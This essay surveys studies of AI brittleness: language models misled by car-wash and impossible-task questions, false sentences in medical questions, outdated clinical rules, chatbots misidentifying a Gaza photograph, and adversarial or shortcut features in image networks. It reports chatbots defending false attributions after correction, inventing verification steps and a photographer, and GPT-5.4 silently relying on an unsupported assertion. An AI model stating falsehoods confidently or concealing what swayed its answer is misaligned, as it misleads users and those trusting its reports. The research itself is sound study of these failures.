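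Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a gap of 0.9, and needing the car lowered the gap by about 2.5. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and asked for reasons, the same model chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

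A right answer can therefore come from a general preference for driving. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the convenient option, and in the other, a small edit removes that requirement. For example, someone going to a car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need to bring the car. The table shows how often some of the models chose the less convenient option, which is right only in the first column.

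| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it also applied requirements that weren't there in nearly a fifth of cases. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which most of those same people had agreed.

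Models missed requirements most often when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. The ten models averaged 73% on those items, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement, and GPT-5.4 scored 47%. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

Tang (2026) found a similar weakness with *BrainBench*, a separate set of 100 questions meant to be easy for people. For example, Tang asked whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat fixed. Eight models averaged 40% on such questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80.3% of all answers right but answered only 74.0% of the questions correctly on every run. Tang did not formally test people on the questions.

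### Knowledge that the model does not use

Models plainly have some information about how car washes work, and Jo tested how to get one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to use it. When asked only the bare question, with a distance of 100 metres, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials. When Jo instead told it to write down the situation and the task before choosing an action, it recommended driving in 17 of 20.

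The instruction contained no information about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. A language model generates each word based on the text so far, including its own, so writing that the car must get there makes "drive" a more likely continuation.

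Whenever the model was wrong, Jo also asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. After wrong answers to the bare question, this follow-up led the model to correct itself 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of knowledge, because the follow-up gives a strong hint, and a model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would do equally well.

The remedy was also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials when it received the same kind of instruction on its own. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in finished products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. The question and the model were the same, so the model had the knowledge but was sensitive to the prompt's wording.

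### Plans for impossible tasks

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether models point out that a task is impossible or work through its details anyway. Their collection, SaliTrap, has 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise, and each includes about six prices, times, distances or other numbers that invite calculation. In one task, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what it will cost. In another, a shopper wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

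An answer counted as avoiding the trap only if it identified the problem at once and did not go on to do the task. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8% of the time, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, did it 8.8% of the time. Among the other answers, some never mentioned the problem, some mentioned it only after a lot of calculation, and some mentioned it early but produced the plan anyway.

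| Model | Avoided the trap | Objected early, then complied | Objected late | Never objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10% | 22% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 17% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 9% | 43% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from Wu and colleagues' other rates, on the assumption that the published rate of "hard" failures includes late objections. Otherwise the categories would add up to more than 100%. If so, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the problem at some point in about 80% of its answers and GLM-5.1 in about 78%. A user who read the whole answer would therefore get some warning about equally often from either model, even though one avoided the trap twice as often as the other.

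The study reports that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it had recognised the trap, but this figure excludes cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. With those included, the rate is about 56% for GLM-5.1 and about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These rates do not describe everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected tasks that made models fail. They tried each draft task on one of four strong models and kept it only if the model failed. If the model identified the problem, another model rewrote the task to hide the problem better. These four models were also among the twelve tested, which puts them at a disadvantage. Few real users ask about tasks like moving sand in a funnel, and the researchers did not measure how often ordinary requests contain a hidden impossibility.

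To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues returned to the tasks where a model had objected early in its answer and then complied. They gave four models only the impossible premise from each task and asked whether it was realistic, and why. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. When the researchers kept the original task but added a note that it might contain an impossible premise, the success rate ranged from 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for GLM-5.1.

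This is good evidence that the models had knowledge they did not use, but only in those cases. The models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers, so they could be expected to identify it again. The test left out the tasks on which a model never objected, where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation. It also included no realistic premises, so a model that called every premise unrealistic would have scored well.

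A proposed remedy is to instruct the model to check first whether the task is physically possible. This raised GLM-5.1's rate of avoiding traps from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every task in the SaliTrap test is impossible, so the test can't detect whether the instruction also makes models too suspicious of ordinary requests.

Li and colleagues' pairs can detect this, and such instructions did little good on them. They tried three instructions on each of four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell when a requirement applied. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. With DeepSeek R1, this added 31 percentage points to the share of answers that applied a requirement that wasn't there.

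### False statements in medical questions

A language model's wrong answer about a diagnosis can harm a patient. Medical software often gives the model extra text with the question, such as the patient's records or documents from a search, and some of that text may be false.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured the effect of adding one false sentence after the answer options in 8,627 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a particular wrong option. In the other, it asserted without evidence that this option was correct. The table shows how often three models then chose the wrong option.

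| Model | After invented evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The models rarely chose these options without the added sentence. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 47% on the original questions to 20% when the sentence gave invented clinical evidence and 13% when it made a bare assertion. The assertion was surprisingly more persuasive than the specific clinical claim, possibly because a model can compare a clinical claim with the other facts in the question, while an assertion contains nothing to check.

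The source of the statement mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the false option rose by 71 percentage points when the sentence attributed the assertion to an authority, 53 points when the source was neutral, and only 4 when it was the patient. This is partly sensible, since a medical student who read that an expert panel had settled on option B might choose it too, and a patient's opinion about the right answer to an exam question deserves less weight.

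More seriously, the answers seldom revealed the influence. In a subset of 1,153 questions with neutral sources, when the question included a bare assertion, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers did not mention it. In 61% of those answers, the model had chosen the false option. A doctor reading one would find an ordinary-looking medical argument and no sign that it rested on a single unsupported sentence.

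### Patients who are upset or mistaken

Patients also describe their own symptoms and habits, and a doctor can't dismiss these statements so easily. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) prepared 240 clinical cases in two versions, one a clean summary and the other with a complication, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient who contradicted the test results.

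In one of the 40 cases with a contradiction, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 identified the alcohol-related damage when the case omitted the denial, but dropped the diagnosis when the denial was included. It reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements in this way, compared with 5.9% for DeepSeek. The size of the difference is uncertain because these percentages represent nine and two reversals, respectively.

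Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4 largely ignored false answers attributed to patients. That seems to conflict with this result, but the models and the statements were different. Patients know whether they drink, so their word on it is relevant evidence, whereas they have no special knowledge of which exam option is correct. The mistake in the drinking case was that the model gave the patient's word more weight than the laboratory results.

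Additional medical training evidently does not guarantee that a model will weigh conflicting statements better. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the findings. A version with additional medical training reversed 14 of 28, or 50%.

Shen and colleagues scored language models' answers on how many relevant facts they picked out, how little irrelevant material they included and how concise they were. When patients described their symptoms in emotional language, GPT-5's score fell by 39% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 40%. Because the score penalises length, a few sympathetic sentences could lower it even if the answer included every important fact.

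*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the effects of user beliefs and emotional tone on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The researchers gave the model 1,870 diagnosis questions from two medical exams and asked it to answer in its own words. The model's answers shifted systematically when the user expressed a belief that contradicted its usual answer. Adding a sentence conveying urgency and anxiety also changed whether some answers were right, but this had less effect than changing the question's content or format.

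The same study rewrote real patients' messages as neutral medical descriptions and gave both versions to several leading models. The neutral versions produced shorter lists of possible diagnoses, and more of the suggestions were plausible. But the lists left out more of the most likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. Neutral wording therefore doesn't always make an answer safer, and someone has to decide whether implausible suggestions or missed conditions matter more.

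### Five phrasings and one wrong answer

A cautious user might rephrase a question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tests this strategy. The study used five small models that can run on an ordinary computer, which makes them attractive to clinics without reliable internet access. Hariprasad asked each question in its original form, in formal clinical language, in plain language, with an instruction to answer as a physician, and with almost no instructions.

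On 200 questions based on the US medical licensing exam, Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, was the most consistent. It gave the same answer to all five phrasings of 127 questions (63.5%), but 77 of those answers were wrong. Its consistent answers were therefore right at most 39% of the time, about the same as its overall accuracy of 40%, so agreement between phrasings did not help show whether this model's answer was correct.

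Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, had nearly the opposite fault. It gave the same answer to all five phrasings on only 19.5% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 48.0% with minimal instructions to 26.5% when the prompt told it to answer as a physician. Rephrasing a question would often have alerted a user to Phi-3 Mini's unreliability, but not to that of Gemma 2, whose errors seem to come from missing medical knowledge or a fixed habit of reasoning that rewording doesn't change.

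These models are far weaker than the leading ones, so the 39% figure can't be applied to leading models. But the problem is general. Rewording a question can reveal a model's sensitivity to wording, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong. This check is even less useful for moral questions, where a verdict can change with the phrasing and no answer key shows which version is right.

### Clinical rules that have changed

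Some facts change after a model's training ends, and rewording the question doesn't fix that. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions he wrote about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and at what age a vaccine is recommended. Without help, accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models could decline to answer but rarely did. Llama 4 Maverick gave wrong answers to 47.8% of the questions, and GPT-6 Astra Pro to 6.6%.

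Epstein also asked each question with the text of the relevant rule attached. Excluding a few questions for which this comparison made no sense, a model got at least one of the two versions wrong in 791 cases. In 684 of them, or 86%, the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right only without the rule.

Most of these errors therefore look like missing knowledge. The questions asked for the rule directly, with no misleading distance or false assertion. The rule's text sometimes contained the answer word for word, which made the second version easy. But even on questions where Epstein found no such overlap, supplying the text corrected 81% of the failures.

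A model may lack the current rule because it learned an older one. Epstein tried to trace 571 wrong answers from the ten models he tested in July, and could classify 153. Of these, 66% gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% matched no rule he could find. Superseded rules therefore account for about 100 answers, or 18% of the total, and the cause of the 418 unclassified errors is unknown. For example, all 28 models got a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults wrong, and 25 of them gave the previous recommendation. When Epstein supplied the current text, all 28 were right.

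People make this mistake too. Epstein, a general practitioner, had based one of his answers for the benchmark on a 2017 review, although the guideline changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong until he corrected the answer in October. Nobody else has yet reviewed the rest of his answers.

The models also made errors on questions where the official guideline makes no recommendation. Epstein included five such questions about immunisation, for which the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. The models recommended something anyway in 82% of their answers to these questions.

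All ten July models became more accurate when Epstein let them search the web, scoring between 84% and 95%. Without search, the same models score between 51.5% and 82.2% in the latest release of the benchmark, although changes in scoring since July make the comparison inexact. Search also improved accuracy on questions where the easiest answer to find online was an old or foreign rule, although Epstein had expected it to do harm there.

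Search can give a model facts newer than its training, such as a new vaccine rule or the events behind a recent news photograph, but it can also bring in false claims. A false sentence from an unreliable web page would reach the model in much the same way as Linzmayer and Elhadad's invented claims. In their test, the strongest model adopted the false answer in a fifth to a half of cases. Epstein's questions had official answers on government websites, so a search had a good chance of finding the right page. A search is less likely to find the right answer when the facts are disputed or not yet published.

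## Chatbots asked to identify a new photograph from Gaza

News photographs are hard to identify for any system that learns from past data, because people often ask about them within hours of publication. On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. When users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where the picture came from, it answered that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018.

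*Grok, is that Gaza?*, by AFP reporters Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), reports that when Grok was challenged about the mistake, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It later admitted the error, but the next day it again told users that the picture came from Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, made the same mistake when AFP tried it, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

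Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament, had posted the picture on 3 August. Grok credited it to Tyler Hicks of the *New York Times*, according to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025). Grok's answer circulated widely, and people accused Caron of spreading disinformation.

Grok misplaced at least three other pictures from Gaza that summer. It identified al-Qattaa's July photograph of another starving child as taken in Yemen in 2016, and readers accused the newspaper *Libération*, which had published it, of manipulation. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) investigated replies to a US senator's post in which Grok gave the same place and year for an Associated Press picture. A fact check by the German broadcaster DW found that Grok had also identified a picture of a girl begging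 for food as taken in Iraq in 2014.

Journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT traced the true origin of one of the disputed pictures with what they called "a simple Google search", according to EBU's *The Gaza hunger crisis*.

### The nearest famous match

xAI, the company that makes Grok, has not explained the answer, so any account of the cause is an inference. The likeliest is that the photograph was newer than Grok's training data, while the picture from Yemen had been in circulation for nearly seven years.

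This could produce a confident mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training data contain 100 captions for pictures of an emaciated girl with her mother. Sixty name Amal Hussain, and the other 40 each name a different child. A model that has learned these frequencies gives Amal Hussain a probability of 60% and each of the others 1%. It gives Mariam Dawwas almost no probability, because her name isn't in the captions. If the model always writes the most probable name, it writes "Amal Hussain" every time, and readers can't tell from the wording that the probability was only 60%. Unlike the toy network that called a pike a dog, which had no way to answer "none of these", a chatbot can write "I don't know", but only if its training has made that reply more likely than a name.

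This would also explain why the error returned after a user corrected it. A correction becomes part of one conversation but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts from the same probabilities when the next person asks. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, made a similar point to AFP.

The case of the girl whom Grok placed in Iraq offers some support for this. According to AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, a Reuters photographer did take pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, and one shows a girl of similar age and features. The fact-checkers found no picture of his that matched the one from Gaza.

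But the age of the training data can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots can search the web, and AFP's picture was already online, with its correct source, at the photo agency Getty. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes what went wrong when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested chatbots on the same task. An ordinary reverse image search compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those in a database. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for those words. A ChatGPT model given a picture of a house damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco searched for roughly "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" and found a shelled kitchen in Ukraine. A description of a starving girl held by her mother would fit the pictures from Gaza and Yemen equally well.

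Diesbach suspected political bias, since he thinks Grok's answers lean towards the views of its owner, Elon Musk. Le Chat made the same error, which suggests that the error can occur without such bias. This evidence is weak, though, because AFP probably asked Le Chat after Grok's claim had spread, and a web search could have returned that claim.

### What people concluded from it

Most people on either side would agree that nobody should pass off an old picture from one war as a new picture from another. If Grok's answer had been correct, Caron would have been lying in this way. He was in fact honest, but believing the false date and place was enough to lead strangers with ordinary moral views to defame him.

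The accusation was also believable because such things do happen. The Jewish Chronicle reports that a news outlet illustrated a social media post about hunger in Gaza with a 2016 photograph of a child in a Yemeni hospital.

The false origin also made the picture seem less urgent and changed whom it appeared to implicate. No one would need to respond today to a photograph from 2018, but a nine-year-old who weighed nine kilograms on 2 August needed food immediately. Placing her in Yemen implied that the parties to that country's civil war were responsible for her hunger, whereas her being in Gaza raised questions about Israel's blockade and the conduct of the war there.

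Supporters of Israel's strategy used Grok's incorrect dating of the pictures to 2016 to argue that the whole crisis was exaggerated, according to The National (2025). Even if Grok had been right, that would have shown only that one set of posts was misleading, and judging the extent of hunger in Gaza would still have required other evidence. Several users worked out the pictures' true origin, but hundreds of reposts of the wrong answer initially drowned them out. Grok's replies to users defended the error in moral terms, with the claim that correcting the pictures' misuse "isn't lying – it's truth".

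### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The Tow Center's test shows that Grok's mistake was common for this kind of task. In August 2025 its researchers gave seven chatbot models ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. GPT-5 identified all three a little over a quarter of the time. If the researchers divided the queries evenly, 40 to a model, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six models gave three between them.

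That standard is strict, since a user may only care about the place, which the models got right more often than the date or the photographer. The researchers also chose events that often attract misinformation. Still, Copilot claimed to have checked a picture of the Myanmar earthquake with several search tools and US copyright records, and concluded that someone named John Smith had taken it in Moscow. Every model wrongly labeled at least one real photograph as AI-generated.

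Chatbots do better on ordinary questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested such questions with the BBC and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, based on their audiences' searches, to the free versions of four chatbots. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They looked for errors of fact, unsupported claims, opinion presented as fact, slanted wording and missing context, and called a problem "significant" if it would materially affect the answer.

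| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20% of answers, and the four chatbots were nearly equal on this measure, at 18% to 22%. Gemini did so badly overall because it often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything. The EBU suggests that its own instruction to the chatbots may have encouraged this. The graders worked for news organisations, which compete with chatbots for readers. Nobody graded answers written by people in the same way, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

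Accuracy depended heavily on whether the facts were settled. Not counting sourcing errors, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, Copilot in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

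The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including some that broadcasters added themselves. The EBU cites OpenAI research that offers a reason: the usual tests of language models give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty, so training favours guessing.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance because the first test had just 362 answers and the second 237. The second set of questions was probably also easier, because the organisers had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories.

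The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. Other tests from 2026 are more favourable to chatbots. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the most sensitive political questions, but that some presented outdated figures or policies as current.

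The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled that June, and every chatbot asked caught the false premise (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). By August, journalists had had weeks to report who shelled the monastery, whereas users asked Grok about Mariam Dawwas within days of the photograph.

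### What live search has changed

Search helps chatbots with new events when they use it and find a good page. Epstein found that search made chatbots more accurate about Australian medical rules, where a government website usually had the answer, but answers about news are less likely to be in one reliable place.

Search has led chatbots to answer questions they used to refuse. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false claims in August 2024 and none a year later, while the rate of false answers nearly doubled. If the answers had stayed equally accurate, ending refusals would have raised that rate by only about 45% (1 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.45). So the answers seem to have become less accurate on these questions, though the false claims in circulation also changed over the year.

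A chatbot can find a page and still report it incorrectly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Tow Center gave eight chatbots with live search extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. About 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity got 37% wrong and ChatGPT got 67% wrong, according to Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?*.

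Sometimes a chatbot doesn't search the web at all. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied that it hadn't happened. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the error to the software that determines when a question needs a search. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that misinformation had misled the user.

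Search can also lead chatbots to the wrong pages. In September 2026 the press freedom group RSF found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

### Brittleness or ordinary error

Only some of these mistakes could be brittleness in the strict sense. A missing link or a propaganda site among the sources is poor sourcing, and the model may have read its source correctly. The error about the pope arose because the right answer to a familiar question had changed. A printed encyclopedia goes out of date in the same way, but readers can check its publication date.

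The Gaza photograph is a better candidate for brittleness because the input was new and the chatbot treated it as something familiar. Some evidence also suggests that irrelevant changes can flip such answers. The Tow Center found that a chatbot might call a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same picture real. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes two wrong answers that Grok gave about the same war video. Grok dated the video and attributed it to Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

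Brittleness also requires good performance on familiar inputs, and the evidence for that is weak here. The Tow Center's pictures included some from 2023 and 2024, which several models could have been trained on, and the models mostly failed on those too. They may simply be bad at tracing photographs. They are better at the related task of using signs, plants and buildings to work out where a picture was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found that some ChatGPT models beat Google's image search at this.

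The lack of warning about errors is easier to establish than the sudden drop in accuracy. A person who had never seen Mariam Dawwas couldn't have named her either, but would probably have admitted not knowing who she was. Hedging didn't help users much in the Tow Center's test, since the models sometimes hedged correct answers and presented wrong ones as certain.

A fairer test would switch off search and ask a model about equally well-known photographs of similar subjects, some from before its training ended and some from after. If accuracy fell sharply at the cut-off while confidence stayed high, the failure would be brittleness. If accuracy was low for both sets, Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas was an ordinary error by a system that people should not have been using to check photographs.

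## What the failures have in common and where they differ

All six cases involve mistakes that surprised people, but the systems made them under quite different conditions.

| Case | Did someone tamper? | How far from training? | Confidence when wrong | Do people make the same error? | What has reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Yes | Almost identical to ordinary photographs | Often above 95% | Rarely, and mostly at a glance | Adversarial training, with some loss of ordinary accuracy |
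| Objects in odd poses | No | Familiar objects, rare views | Usually low, sometimes very high | At a glance, but seldom with time to look | Larger training sets; some chatbots do well |
| Go programs | Yes, with legal moves | Positions that self-play almost never produces | Above 99% until shortly before the loss | A player with a few months' experience can avoid it | Training on ring positions and deeper search, though new attacks still win |
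| Driverless cars | No | Rare road situations | Not public | People enter closed lanes too, at an unknown rate | Software changes; Waymo has also left the freeways |
| Language models misled by a detail | Only in some tests | Ordinary words, unusual combination | Fluent, with few warnings | Some do: 28.5% would walk to the car wash | Extended reasoning and better instructions, unreliably |
| Chatbots and the Gaza photograph | No | Probably newer than the training data | Firm wording, even when challenged | People misidentify photographs too, but can more easily admit ignorance | Web search, when it finds the right page |

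Tampered inputs aren't always far from the training data, and some failures involve no tampering. An altered photograph can look identical to an ordinary one, and nobody had altered the photograph of Mariam Dawwas. High confidence comes closest to being common to all the failures, but Inception-v3 usually had low confidence when it misclassified objects in odd poses. Researchers have good experimental evidence for three causes, but each explains only some of the failures.

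### Patterns that people do not use

Pictures contain patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that altered images fool networks by changing such patterns. Their definitions use two labels, +1 and −1. If y is the correct label of a picture x, and f(x) is the strength of some feature in it, then:

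usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ

Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and a faint texture averages 0.3 in cats and −0.3 in dogs, so its usefulness is 0.3. If an attacker can shift the texture by 0.5 within the budget, its usefulness under attack is −0.2, and it indicates the wrong animal. If ear shape averages 0.8 in cats and −0.8 in dogs, and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.7. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the texture "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, because both improve its accuracy.

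To show that non-robust features predict labels, the researchers altered each training picture very slightly until a standard network gave it a chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

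| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class relabelled as one other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the best evidence, even though its scores are the lowest. If every dog were relabelled "cat", for example, a learner that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs cats, and would get almost every ordinary picture wrong. The networks got 43.7% right, so they must have learned what the alterations added. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because the alterations may also have added traces of features that people do use.

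Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. The linear explanation covers how tiny changes add up, and this finding adds a reason why networks are sensitive to those changes.

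An image altered to fool one network often fools another, partly because networks that learn the same faint patterns have the same weakness. When the researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from them also tended to be most easily fooled by images made for the original network. Shared patterns may also explain how Nie and colleagues could fool commercial chatbots using openly available networks.

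The explanation doesn't cover every altered image. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and were useless for training them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" because they mislead a network without adding or removing features of the data.

Non-robust features explain only one of the six cases well, the altered images. KataGo's opponent hid nothing, anyone can see that an overturned school bus looks different, and any reader can see the distance in the car wash question.

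### Networks that recognised the hospital

Shortcuts also predict the right answer in the training data, but they can fail in a new place without tampering. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data and 1.0% in the Indiana data.

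A network that can tell Mount Sinai scans from NIH scans can therefore predict pneumonia quite well without using any information from the lungs. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a scan came from, it was right for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans.

They measured performance by AUC. This is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia scan and one other scan, in which the network gives the pneumonia scan the higher score. Ties count as half. About 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan therefore puts 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs in the right order. Another 25% of pairs are ties because both scans come from the same hospital, and half of those brings the total to about 0.86. On the actual test scans, this ranking scored 0.861.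 The trained network got these results:

| Test scans | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 probably occurred because the combined test had exaggerated the network's skill, not because the network read lungs worse at an unfamiliar hospital in Indiana. It scored no better than 0.815 on scans from either familiar hospital alone, where recognising the hospital could not help. The Indiana figure is uncertain, since only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia.

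An experiment with artificial samples supports this reading. Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each training hospital and varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. A network trained on samples in which one hospital's pneumonia rate was roughly ten times the other's did better on new scans from those hospitals than one trained on equal rates, but the improvement did not carry over to scans from Indiana.

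Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on scans from even more lopsided sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a training set, with all the COVID-19 scans taken from scientific papers and websites and all the others from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, predicted the disease perfectly.

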